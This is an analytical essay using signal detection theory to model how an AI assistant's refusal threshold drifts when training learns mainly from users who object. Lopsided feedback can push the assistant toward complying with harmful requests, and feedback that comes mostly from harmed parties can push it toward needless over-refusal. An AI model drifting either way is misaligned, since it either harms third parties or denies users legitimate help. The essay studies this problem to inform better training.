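# How refusal thresholds drift when models learn only from users who object

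## Refusing a request as a signal detection problem

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests and refuse the rest, usually because an answer might help someone do harm. Each refusal is a judgment on uncertain evidence, because the assistant has only the request and perhaps some earlier conversation, and people with very different purposes can type the same words. Every assistant therefore has, in effect, a refusal threshold, which is how harmful a request must appear before the assistant refuses it. Developers shape that threshold in training, and they can train on users' reactions to the assistant's replies. Those reactions are lopsided, because a user who was refused has a reason to complain and a user who got help with a fraud does not. This is called selective feedback, since the assistant's decision affects whether feedback arrives. It could make the threshold drift,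 which means it moves without anyone deciding to move it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's assistant Claude should behave, describes a user who asks which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. If 1,000 users send that message, most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and a few might want to hurt someone. The judgment is hard because Claude cannot tell them apart from identical messages, so its reply works as a policy toward the whole group. Anthropic thinks Claude should probably answer, because the information is easy to find and useful to know, and suspicion would insult the people with good reasons for asking. A request for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home deserves more hesitation. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could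 use the help to harm others.

Here, a harmful request is one that the assistant should refuse, all things considered, and a harmless request is one that it should answer. The sender's character does not settle whether a request is harmful. A blameless chemistry student may send a request that the assistant should refuse, and will be annoyed by the refusal.

### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory, the standard tool for yes-or-no decisions like whether to refuse a request, comes from psychology. In *Signal Detection Theory*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wixted (2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century studies of how people compare weights. People who lift two nearly equal weights sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier. Fechner proposed that the sensation varies from one lift to the next, so the lighter weight sometimes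 feels heavier. On this account, people who make the mistake are accurately reporting a misleading sensation, not guessing at random.

The same account applies to an assistant if apparent harm takes the place of heaviness. Suppose the assistant gives every request an internal score for how harmful it looks. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but there are exceptions. A programmer's question about how to kill a process may score high because of its wording, and a careful fraudster may get a low score by making a request sound like office work. A plot of how often each score occurs for each kind of request shows two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the harmless one on the left and the harmful one on the right. The refusal threshold is a vertical line across them. The assistant refuses requests to the right of the line and answers the rest.

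There are four possible outcomes. Refusing a harmful request is a correct refusal (a "hit" in signal detection), and answering it is harmful compliance (a "miss"). Refusing a harmless request is a needless refusal (a "false alarm", which AI researchers often call over-refusal), and answering it is a proper answer. Textbooks call a proper answer a "correct rejection", which is an awkward name here because the assistant hasn't refused anything.

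Raising the threshold for refusal lets through more harmless requests but also more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Ghaffarzadegan, in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, explains this with the example of a police officer who must decide which suspects to search. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once unless guilty and innocent people come to look more different.

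Some language models contain something close to such a score. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) averaged the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, first over a set of harmful prompts and then over a set of harmless ones. The difference between a model's two averages is a direction, and a prompt's "harmfulness score" is how far its activations lie along that direction. Harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones, with some overlap. When the researchers deleted the direction from the models' computations, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell almost to zero in one model and below 15% in the other two, which is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

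Their main finding fits the picture of a line across two curves even better. In languages with little text on the web, such as Swahili and Yoruba, the models refused only 43.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 87.9% in languages such as English and French. The scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in those languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower, so fewer reached the range where refusal begins. A single score with a single threshold is still a simplification, since the researchers improved their own classifier by giving it ten directions instead of one. The experiment also involved no user feedback, so it supports the threshold model but provides no evidence about drift.

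### Measuring sensitivity and the threshold

Two numbers describe an assistant in this picture. Sensitivity, which psychologists write as d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It expresses how well the assistant's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, wherever the threshold sits. The threshold itself, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. An outsider cannot see the curves but can count refusals and work backwards. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

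d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the curve's area to its left. The point's position is measured from the middle of the curve in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's width. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 68% of the area lies within one standard deviation of the middle, which leaves about 16% at each end, so z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.84) is about 1.

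We can check the formulas by setting zero at the midpoint between the peaks. The harmful peak is then at d'/2, the harmless peak at −d'/2, and the line at c. z(H) is the signed distance from the line to the harmful peak, d'/2 − c, and z(F) is the signed distance from the line to the harmless peak, −d'/2 − c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d', and adding them gives −2c, which is why the formula for c multiplies the sum by minus one half.

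A higher c means fewer refusals. At c = 0 the line is midway between the peaks, and the assistant makes errors at the same rate on both kinds of request. The sign convention varies between studies. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, and Wixted's article omits it from the formula. Studies also differ in what counts as a "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models choose to act, so a high c in their work means a model acts too little. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict their own refusals and used the convention followed here, in which a positive c means a model leans toward predicting compliance.

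Two numbers are needed because accuracy depends on both sensitivity (d') and bias (c). Wixted gives the example of two people who study a list of faces and then take a memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a d' of 2, so they tell old faces from new equally well, but averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. The second person scores lower because they are readier to say "old", with a c of −1.

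If an assistant refuses a smaller share of harmful requests, it may have become worse at recognising harm, or its threshold for refusing may have risen. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) raises the same problem about people who watch a display for rare targets and catch fewer of them over time. False alarms, which here are refusals of harmless requests, distinguish the two explanations. A drop in sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, whereas a higher threshold lowers both. A threshold drift toward fewer refusals should therefore reduce both correct and needless refusals, and a test that contains only harmful requests would miss the drop in needless ones.

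This analysis assumes that both curves are normal distributions of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption "particularly suspect", and testing it requires more than a record of yes-or-no decisions. If the widths differ, moving only the threshold will somewhat change the computed d'.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, a base rate of 2%. If d' is 3 and c is 0, the refusal threshold is midway between the two peaks, 1.5 standard deviations from each. The assistant then refuses 93.3% of the harmful requests and 6.7% of the harmless ones. That makes about 187 correct refusals, 13 harmful compliances, 655 needless refusals and 9,145 proper answers.

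More than three quarters of the assistant's 842 refusals are needless, even though it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless requests, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. Raising the refusal criterion c to 0.5 would cut needless refusals to about 223 but raise the number of harmful requests it complies with to about 32. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

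Good recent models reach a d' of roughly 3 on test sets. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated refusal as signal detection in this way and estimated d' for 13 models. They found 3.14 for GPT-6-Astra and 2.88 for Claude-Opus-5.5, but from only 28 to 30 requests. Their estimate of 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model, is more reliable because it comes from 850 requests. Across all 13 models, d' ranged from 0.98 to 4.08. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe partial help as non-refusals, so these figures describe refusals only in the narrow sense.

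The starting threshold of zero is a simplifying assumption. Across the models in that experiment, the average c was above zero under every type of system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation), so the models leaned toward answering. The test requests were also unusual, because many of the harmless ones came from a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous. Much ordinary traffic consists of requests about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which no sensible assistant would refuse. A needless refusal rate of 6.7% would be implausibly high across all ordinary traffic, so the 10,000 requests are better thought of as requests on touchy subjects.

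### Who objects to what

An objection is any sign of dissatisfaction that training treats as negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, a written complaint, or a rephrased request. The objection rate is the probability that a given kind of outcome leads to an objection. There are good reasons to expect this rate to differ across the four outcomes.

The 655 users who were needlessly refused are the obvious ones to complain, because they know they asked for something reasonable and did not get it. Their objections point to real mistakes that a developer would want to learn from.

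But the 187 users who met a correct refusal didn't get what they wanted either. A fraudster can press thumbs-down when the assistant declines to write a phishing email. Others, like the chemistry student, will object sincerely. A thumbs-down alone doesn't distinguish these users from the 655, so a training process that treats every objection to a refusal as proof of an error will also count correct refusals as errors.

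Harmful compliance draws fewer objections than mistaken refusal. In most of the 13 cases the requester got what they wanted. The person with cause to object is often outside the conversation, such as the owner of an emptied bank account, who may never learn that an assistant was involved and has no way to rate its reply. But some requests endanger the user who makes them, and that user or their family may complain, though probably to the company or the press and some time after the reply.

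Users also object to answers when the assistant was right to respond, and with 9,145 such answers, there could be many objections. These users complain that the answer was wrong, dull or too long. Their complaints matter for quality but have no bearing on whether the assistant should have refused.

| Outcome | Requests | Would the requester object? | Would anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 655 | Often, and with reason | Rarely |
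| Correct refusal | 187 | Often, whether sincere or not | Rarely |
| Harmful compliance | 13 | Seldom, unless the answer hurt them | Victims, if they learn of it |
| Proper answer | 9,145 | Sometimes, about quality | Rarely |

The entries in the last two columns are expectations based on users' motives, and only data on real users can confirm them. Ghaffarzadegan's police officer faces a related imbalance, because the officer finds out whether a suspicion was right only by searching the suspect. The assistant is worse off in one respect, because a user's objection to a refusal shows only that the user is unhappy, not whether the refusal was right.

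Suppose, then, that an assistant learns from objections and from nothing else. What happens to c?

The direction in which the refusal threshold c drifts depends on whose objections reach the developer. If they come mainly from users whom the assistant refused, they ask for fewer refusals and push c up. Objections from people hurt by its answers, or from their families and lawyers, push c down by asking for more refusals. A developer who listened only to this second group could end up with an assistant that refuses far too much, and Anthropic writes that overcautious refusal has "its own serious costs".

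## Theory: why objections alone raise the refusal threshold

A simple learning rule is enough to produce drift. Suppose the refusal threshold c rises by a small fixed step whenever a user objects to a refusal, and falls by the same step whenever someone reports that the assistant helped with a harmful request. Otherwise it does not change. This rule is greatly simplified, since real training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model and has no single setting for refusals. It shows how the direction of drift depends on who objects, but not how often real users object, so the objection rates below are invented.

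### The drift equation

Let p be the base rate, and let H and F be, as before, the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the assistant refuses. Three more numbers describe the feedback: a is the objection rate for needless refusals, b is the objection rate for correct refusals, and m is the share of harmful compliances that someone reports. The average movement of the threshold per request is then:

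expected movement = step × [a(1 − p)F + bpH − mp(1 − H)]

Each term in the brackets is the frequency of an outcome multiplied by the chance that it produces feedback. Refused harmless requests make up (1 − p)F of all requests, and a fraction a of those users object. Refused harmful requests make up pH, and a fraction b of those users object. Both kinds of objection push the threshold up. Answered harmful requests make up p(1 − H), and only the fraction m that someone reports pushes the threshold down. Objections to proper answers are complaints about quality, so they are not included in the brackets.

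In the running example of 10,000 requests, with 200 harmful ones, a d' of 3 and a threshold of zero, the brackets add up to 655a + 187b − 13m. The upward terms have much larger coefficients because refusals are far more common than harmful compliances. If refused users object at the same rate whether or not the refusal was right, the threshold will rise unless the reporting rate for harmful compliances is over 60 times the objection rate. If a fifth of refused users object, no reporting rate is high enough to stop the rise, since m cannot exceed 100%.

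### Where the threshold settles

The threshold need not rise forever. As it rises, the assistant refuses less and complies with more harmful requests, so the upward push weakens and the downward push may grow. The two cancel at a balance point, where the expected step is zero. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, call this the "equilibrium criterion". Its location depends on the ratios between a, b and m, so halving all three would slow the learning without moving the balance point.

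| Who objects | a | b | m | Balance point | Needless refusals | Harmful compliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected by an error, and nobody else | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 61 | 61 |
| The same people, plus everyone correctly refused | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 | 11 | 105 |
| Some needlessly refused users, few harmed parties | 20% | 0 | 1% | 1.7 | 6 | 119 |
| Some refused users of both kinds, few harmed parties | 20% | 20% | 1% | 3.2 | 0 | 190 |
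| Refused users only | 20% | 20% | 0 | None: c keeps rising | Towards 0 | Towards 200 |
| Mainly harmed parties | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | −0.6 | 1,727 | 4 |

If every error produces a correction and nothing else does, the threshold settles where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. Mark Kac showed in *A note on learning signal detection* (1962) that error correction can bring a detector of noisy pulses to the point where false alarms and misses are equally probable. In the running example, this point is near c = 1.0, with about 61 errors of each kind.

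The threshold keeps moving around its balance point, because each new error still moves it up or down. Bershad and Sklansky (1971), in *Threshold learning and Brownian motion*, modeled such a threshold as a particle that random collisions jostle while a force pulls it in a particular direction. With a step of 0.01, the threshold in our example would stay within about 0.1 of its balance point most of the time.

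At this balance point the assistant refuses 200 requests, which equals the number of harmful requests, although 61 of the refused requests are harmless. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Koß and colleagues note that people also do it in tasks with feedback. Even for someone who minds both errors equally, a threshold of 1.3 would be slightly better, since it would produce 109 errors instead of 123. Similarly, according to *An Adaptive Approach to Human Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Myung, 1992), experiments repeatedly find that people choose a less extreme cutoff than the best one, and Thomas offered an explanation in 1973 based on how people learn the cutoff.

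Complete and truthful feedback therefore leads to a tolerable result, but objections to correct refusals push the threshold too high. If people object to correct refusals as reliably as people affected by errors object to those errors, the threshold rises until correct and mistaken refusals together are only as common as harmful compliances. This happens at a threshold between 1.5 and 1.6, where the assistant answers more than half of the harmful requests.

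Low reporting makes this much worse. Suppose a fifth of needlessly refused users object and someone reports 1% of harmful compliances. If correctly refused users never object, the threshold settles at about 1.7 and the assistant answers 59% of harmful requests. If a fifth of them object too, it settles at about 3.2 and the assistant answers 95%. Needless refusals have almost vanished by then, so the threshold depends almost entirely on how often people object to correct refusals and how often they report harmful compliances. The share of harmful requests refused, H, is then roughly m/(b + m), or about 5% here. A developer therefore needs to know how often users object to correct refusals, as well as how often they object to mistakes.

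If nobody reports harmful compliance, the threshold has no balance point, because the downward term is zero and the upward terms are always positive. The rise slows as the assistant refuses less, because fewer refusals lead to fewer objections. With a step of 0.01 and a fifth of refused users objecting, the threshold takes about 14,000 requests to climb from 0 to 1, another 47,000 to reach 2 and another 178,000 to reach 3. By then the assistant answers 93% of harmful requests.

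Under the same equation, an assistant can also become overcautious. If only one refused user in a thousand objects but someone reports half of all harmful compliances, the threshold falls to about −0.6 and the assistant needlessly refuses 1,727 people. If people reported harm but no refused users objected, the threshold would keep falling.

### What the developer would see

Suppose a developer tracks objections on a dashboard while the refusal threshold rises. A fifth of refused users object, whether or not the refusal was right, and nobody reports it when the model complies with a harmful request.

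| Threshold c | Needless refusals | Correct refusals | Harmful compliances | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 655 | 187 | 13 | 168 |
| 0.5 | 223 | 168 | 32 | 78 |
| 1.0 | 61 | 138 | 62 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 62 | 138 | 13 |

As c goes from 0 to 1, objections fall from 168 to 40, while harmful compliances rise from 13 to 62. The dashboard doesn't count harmful compliances, so the developer has good reason to think the assistant is improving.

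Part of the improvement is real. The first unit of drift spares 594 people a needless refusal and adds 48 or 49 harmful compliances, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1 that many developers might accept for mild harms. The next unit spares 59 people and adds 77 harmful compliances. The dashboard shows an improvement in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop.

The objections also become less trustworthy as they become rarer. At c = 0, about 22% of them come from people whom the assistant was right to refuse. The proportion rises to 69% at c = 1 and 96% at c = 2. A developer who sampled complaints early on and found most of them justified would be badly wrong to assume the same of later ones.

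A better learning rule would not help if it had the same target. Busemeyer and Myung proposed that people tune a cutoff by hill climbing, which means changing it, checking whether their payoff improved, and continuing in the same direction if it did. Under certain conditions this method finds the cutoff with the highest payoff, which simple error correction generally misses. But if the payoff is a low number of objections, hill climbing keeps raising the threshold, as in the table's first column. It has no stopping point whenever correct refusals are at least as likely to draw objections as harmful compliances are to draw reports, whereas error correction stops at 1.6 when everyone objects. A developer who repeatedly tests two versions of an assistant and keeps the one with fewer complaints is using hill climbing.

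### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

Ghaffarzadegan simulated the same trap in 2008, using the example of the police officer. In each trial the officer judges how suspicious someone looks, a value called x, and searches if x reaches the threshold. After an error the threshold moves towards x:

change in threshold = (x − threshold)/τ

The constant τ (tau) sets how slowly the officer learns. If the officer searches an innocent person, x was above the threshold, so the threshold rises. If the officer finds out that a guilty person walked away, x was below the threshold, so the threshold falls. The threshold stays the same after a correct decision.

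Ghaffarzadegan first told the officer whether each suspect was guilty, even those the officer hadn't searched. Half the suspects were guilty and d' was 1, which made the task much harder than in our refusal example. The threshold started far too low but moved to the best position, halfway between the peaks, and the officer was eventually searching about half of the suspects.

Then Ghaffarzadegan removed the feedback about people the officer did not search. The officer now has to assume that some share of them, here called q, is guilty. If q is 1, the officer treats every decision not to search as a mistake, and the threshold ends up much too low. If q is 0, the officer treats every such decision as correct. Searches of innocent people still push the threshold up, but nothing pushes it down, so it rises until the officer no longer notices any mistaken searches.

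Ghaffarzadegan also checked whether the model could reproduce an experiment by Elwin and colleagues, in which people who got feedback only after saying "yes" became too reluctant to say it. Many different settings reproduced the result, from a skilled judge who assumes that every "no" was right (d' of 1.5, q of 0) to someone who can barely tell the cases apart and assumes that 15% of the "no" decisions were wrong (d' of 0.25, q of 0.15). In all of them, the simulated person underestimated how many cases they had missed. The mechanism can therefore produce the human result, but because so many settings fit, this is weak evidence that people learn this way.

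For an assistant, a search corresponds to a refusal, and a guilty person who walks away corresponds to harmful compliance. Reading silence as success means that q is 0, so m is 0 in the drift equation.

An officer never searches less because a search turned up drugs, but the assistant's threshold rises even when a user objects to a correct refusal. These objections make the threshold rise much faster. In the running example, it takes about 47,000 requests to climb from 1 to 2 if a fifth of all refused users object. If only needlessly refused users objected, at the same rate, it would take about 600,000, because the assistant makes so few needless refusals once the threshold is this high.

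Friedman, Carterette and colleagues (1968), in *Comparisons of some learning models for response bias in signal detection*, found that people did not discount feedback that was often wrong. Their 330 students listened for a faint tone in noise, and in most groups a lamp after each trial indicated whether the tone had been there. For some groups the tone was present in half the trials, but false feedback made the "tone" lamp light up in three quarters of them. These students became about as ready to say "yes" as students who received accurate feedback and were played the tone in three quarters of trials. Their readiness depended on how often the lamp lit up, not on whether it was right. The researchers had led everyone to believe the lamps, so the students had little reason to be suspicious. A training process that takes every objection at face value likewise does not discount mistaken ones.

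### How much depends on the assumptions

If nobody reports harmful compliance, the threshold drifts upward whether or not the step size is fixed, because every step is upward. The step size does affect the balance points. With Ghaffarzadegan's rule, which takes larger steps when x is further from the threshold, the balance point for pure error correction drops from 1.0 to about 0.85. If everyone who is correctly refused also objects, the balance point is about 1.5, nearly the same as with a fixed step.

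An objection moves the threshold further when the refused request lies further above it. Harmful requests tend to lie far above the threshold and needlessly refused ones just above it, so an objection to a correct refusal moves the threshold almost four times as far, on average, as an objection to a needless one. If both groups of users objected at the same rate, objections to the 187 correct refusals at c = 0 would raise the threshold slightly more in total than objections to the 655 needless ones.

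Animal experiments also count against fixed steps. In *Influence of reinforcement and its omission on trial-by-trial changes of response bias*, Stüttgen, Dietl and colleagues trained four rats to sort sounds into two categories and rewarded correct choices of one category more often than the other. None of their three fixed-step models captured how the rats' thresholds moved. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025), a later study of rats and pigeons, found that rats adjusted more after a reward for classifying a difficult sound than for an easy one.

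The rats also differed from the drift equation in a more basic way, because rewards changed their later choices but missing out on a reward had almost no effect. An assistant that learned like this would respond to satisfied users and ignore the rest. This is not necessarily safer than learning from objections, because a threshold adjusted only after successes is unstable. Koß and colleagues explain why using Dorfman and Biderman's 1971 model, in which each of the four outcomes can move the threshold by its own amount. The threshold settles if only errors move it, but if only correct responses do, each reward makes the rewarded response more likely, which leads to more rewards for that response, until the learner never chooses anything else.

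The drift equation gives silence no weight, but a developer might treat it as mild approval of whatever the assistant did. Suppose each silent user counts as one hundredth of an objection, in favour of answering if the assistant answered and in favour of refusing if it refused. At c = 0, with a fifth of refused users objecting, there are 168 real objections, and silence adds a net upward push worth another 85. At c = 2 there are only 13 real objections, but silence adds the equivalent of 99. The total push still weakens as refusals become rare, from 253 to 112, but it levels off at about 100 instead of falling to zero, because nearly everyone gets an answer and nearly all of them are silent.

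That calculation probably overstates the effect, because in it a silent user with a recipe question moves the threshold as much as someone with a borderline chemistry question. If an assistant learned more from difficult cases, as the rats did, easy requests would move it much less.

The opposite approach is to assume that some silent answers were harmful, as Ghaffarzadegan's officer does when q is above 0. This would supply the missing downward push, but the developer would need the right value of q, which in the running example is about 0.15% when c is 0 and 0.63% when c is 1. The developer could not work out either figure from users' silence, and a value that was right at the start would soon be too low.

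Factors other than feedback may also limit the threshold's rise. Stüttgen and colleagues stabilise their reward-learning model with a "leak", which pulls the threshold slightly back towards neutral after each trial. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during training, which could have a similar effect. If the leak removes one part in 100,000 of the threshold's distance from zero with each request, and the other settings are as before, with no reports of harm, the threshold stops at about 1.7. The leak prevents endless drift, but the stopping point depends on the leak's strength and the step size, not on how much harm the assistant does.

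The equation also assumes a single threshold, but even people may not have one. *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?* (Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby, 2026) tests whether people store a cutoff and compare each case with it, or learn which response goes with which kind of case. A stored cutoff should fade during a long wait between trials, while learned associations should suffer if feedback comes late. In the experiment, delaying feedback by 3.5 seconds slowed learning, but a longer wait between trials did not. This favours learned associations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers included the participants they had excluded as outliers. A stored cutoff could also explain the results if late feedback interferes with updating it.

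If an assistant also learns case by case, the drift would be uneven. Objections about chemistry questions would change its answers about chemistry but have little effect on requests about, say, computer security. The equation would then apply to each subject separately, with its own base rate and objection rates. The average threshold over all subjects could look steady while the threshold for one of them rose. Experiments would be needed to show whether language models have a single threshold.

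Finally, the equation holds sensitivity (d') constant, although feedback may change it. Objections to needless refusals could raise d' by teaching an assistant to recognise harmless requests that sound dangerous. But if users also object to correct refusals, the assistant could learn that some harmful requests are fine, which would lower d'.

With pure error correction, raising sensitivity (d') from 3 to 4 cuts the errors at the balance point from 61 of each kind to 24. But if correct refusals draw objections as reliably as errors do, the assistant with a d' of 4 still ends up answering half of all harmful requests, because the feedback rewards it for answering them even though it can tell them apart from harmless ones very well.

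## Theory: how the base rate of harmful requests changes the drift

The drift equation gives the point where feedback stops moving the refusal threshold. It doesn't determine whether that is a good place for the threshold, which depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is.

### The best threshold for given costs

The threshold is in the right place if refusing and answering a request that scores exactly at the threshold have the same expected loss. If answering has the higher expected loss, the assistant should refuse that request, so the threshold is too high.

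For a request with score x, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, the odds of harm are:

odds of harm = [p/(1 − p)] × e^(d'x)

The first factor is the odds before anyone has read the request. The second is the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve. At the midpoint the curves are equally high, so the score leaves the odds unchanged. Multiplying the odds by the cost of a harmful compliance, setting the result equal to the cost of a needless refusal and solving for x gives the best threshold, c*:

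c* = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a harmful compliance)] / d'

Michael Landy's handbook chapter, also called *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule but measures the threshold from the harmless peak, so every threshold is larger by d'/2. Each cost in the formula is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same request. For a harmful request, that is how much worse complying is than refusing, so the cost is small if the requester could find the answer with a search engine.

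In the running example, 2% of requests are harmful and d' is 3. If a harmful compliance is as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold is about 1.30, where a request is as likely to be harmful as harmless. If a harmful compliance is 50 times as bad, the best threshold is almost exactly 0, and about one in 50 requests at that threshold is harmful. Refusing 50 such requests means 49 needless refusals to prevent one harmful compliance, which is as bad as 50 needless refusals.

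The rarity of a threat is a reason to raise the alarm less readily, while its severity is a reason to raise it more readily. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where bombs are rare but missing one is a disaster. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make a related argument to philosophers who think that moral values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands. They argue that such thresholds cannot be set without base-rate information. Similarly, an AI developer who has decided only that helping a fraudster is 50 times as bad as turning away an honest customer still needs to know how common fraudsters are before setting a refusal threshold.

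The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad one kind of error would have to be relative to the other for a given threshold to be best. When every error produces a correction and nothing else does, the balance point is near 1.0. That threshold is best if a harmful compliance is about two and a half times as bad as a needless refusal, though nobody chose that ratio. When a fifth of all refused users object and someone reports 1% of harmful compliances, the threshold settles at about 3.2, which is best only if a needless refusal is about 270 times as bad as helping with harm. The overcautious assistant, whose corrections come mainly from harmed parties, has a threshold of −0.6, which is best if a harmful compliance is roughly 270 times as bad as a needless refusal.

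Correcting both errors equally therefore finds the best threshold only by luck. Koß and colleagues point out that the threshold that produces probability matching depends only on how often each kind of stimulus appears, not on the rewards. An assistant that learned this way would settle near 1.0 whether the harmful 2% of requests were about pranks or poisons. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* calls this kind of matching "simply a standard signal detection model with a suboptimal criterion". The fully informed police officer in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation found the best threshold only because guilt and innocence were equally common and both errors counted equally, which made the best threshold the same as the balance point.

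Making each correction proportional to the seriousness of the error does not solve the problem either. If both errors were equally serious, the two corrections would be the same size and the threshold would still settle near 1.0. For it to settle at 1.30, the downward step after a harmful compliance would have to be 0.3 times the upward step.

### When the people objecting are right

At a threshold of 0, 655 of the 842 refused users in the running example asked for something harmless. If a harmful compliance is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, 0 is also the best threshold, so the developer should keep it even though nearly four in five of the people complaining would have a real grievance. Even a justified objection to one refusal is therefore not enough to show that the policy is wrong.

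Objections become less reliable as the refusal threshold rises, because raising it lets through harmless requests faster than harmful ones. How early this happens depends on the base rate of harmful requests. The table shows the share of refusals that are correct when d' is 3. If all refused users are equally likely to object, this is also the share of objections that come from users the assistant was right to refuse.

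| Base rate | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 73% |
| 2% | 22% | 69% | 96% |
| 20% | 78% | 97% | Over 99% |

When one request in five is harmful, most objections are unjustified from the start, but when only one in 500 is harmful, an objection remains a fairly good sign of a mistake until the threshold is well above 1.

Users with a real grievance may be more willing to complain. Suppose needlessly refused users object four times as often as correctly refused ones. At a base rate of 2%, objections from correctly refused users then make up 7% of the total at c = 0, 36% at c = 1 and 87% at c = 2. The higher objection rate among needlessly refused users delays the decline in the share of justified objections but does not prevent it.

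### Three topics, three best thresholds

Harmful requests are much more common on some topics than on others. Suppose three topics have base rates of 0.2%, 2% and 20%, d' is 3 in each, and a harmful compliance is always 50 times as bad as a needless refusal. The table compares the best threshold for each topic with the balance point that perfect error correction would reach, and gives the number of errors per 10,000 requests.

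| Base rate | Best threshold | Needless refusals there | Harmful compliances there | Balance point | Errors of each kind there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.77 | 117 | 5 | 1.57 | 11 |
| 2% | 0 | 655 | 13 | 1.00 | 61 |
| 20% | −0.84 | 2,042 | 19 | 0.36 | 253 |

In the riskiest topic, the assistant should refuse a quarter of all harmless requests, a rate that would be far too high in the safest one. Even perfect error correction leaves the threshold too high in all three topics, and the gap widens with the base rate, from 0.8 in the safest topic to 1.0 in the middle one and 1.2 in the riskiest.

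The threshold also drifts fastest per request in the riskiest topic. Suppose each topic's threshold starts at its best value, a fifth of refused users object, nobody reports harmful compliance, and each objection raises the threshold by 0.01. The threshold then rises by 1 after about 1,700 requests in the riskiest topic and about 150,000 in the safest. This happens because a more cautious assistant refuses more users, who can then object. At the best thresholds, it refuses 40% of requests in the riskiest topic and just over 1% in the safest.

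Risky topics usually get fewer requests, though, which slows the rise in their thresholds. Suppose that out of every 100,000 requests, 90,000 belong to the safest topic, 9,000 to the middle one and 1,000 to the riskiest. If objections affect only the topic they come from, all three thresholds now rise at about the same pace, each gaining 1 after 150,000 to 170,000 requests across all topics.

An objection in one topic may also move the thresholds in others. Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, and training it to refuse less could spread in the same way. At the best thresholds, every 100,000 requests would produce about 238 objections from the safest topic, 151 from the middle one and 80 from the riskiest. If every objection moved all three thresholds by a full step, more than four fifths of the upward push on the riskiest topic's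 threshold would come from objections in the other two topics. All three thresholds would rise by 1 after about 53,000 requests, and the assistant would then answer 18 of every 200 harmful requests in the riskiest topic instead of 2. If an objection moved the other topics' thresholds by only a tenth of a step, the initial push on the riskiest topic's threshold would be about 50% larger than without spreading.

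This problem remains even when every error produces a correction. If the assistant has one threshold for all three topics, the harmless requests that make up most of the large topic mostly determine where it settles. It settles at about 1.3, where the assistant answers 86 of the 200 harmful requests in the riskiest topic. If that topic had its own threshold and the same feedback, the threshold would settle at 0.36 and the assistant would answer 25 of them.

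Even the best single threshold is a poor compromise. Here it is about 0.42, which lets through 28 of the 200 harmful requests in the riskiest topic and needlessly refuses about 2,450 people in the safest one, compared with 1,050 at that topic's own best threshold. So spreading can also do harm in the other direction, for example if alarm about dangerous biology made an assistant refuse more questions about ordinary medicine.

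Rutgers University collected 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of Americans between July 2025 and June 2026. Its *State of the Prompt* project found that health was the largest of 28 subjects, accounting for one conversation in ten. Changes in how an assistant handles this large and mostly harmless topic may carry over to the smaller, dangerous topic of toxins and pathogens.

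These calculations assume that harmful requests look equally harmful in every topic. If a model scores questions about pathogens as more suspicious than questions about cooking, its scores already reflect some of the difference in base rates, so its thresholds need to differ less between topics.

### When refusals change who asks

So far the base rate has stayed fixed while the threshold moved. In practice, the assistant's behaviour may change who uses it, and therefore the base rate. Two such changes seem likely enough to work through, but both are modelling assumptions.

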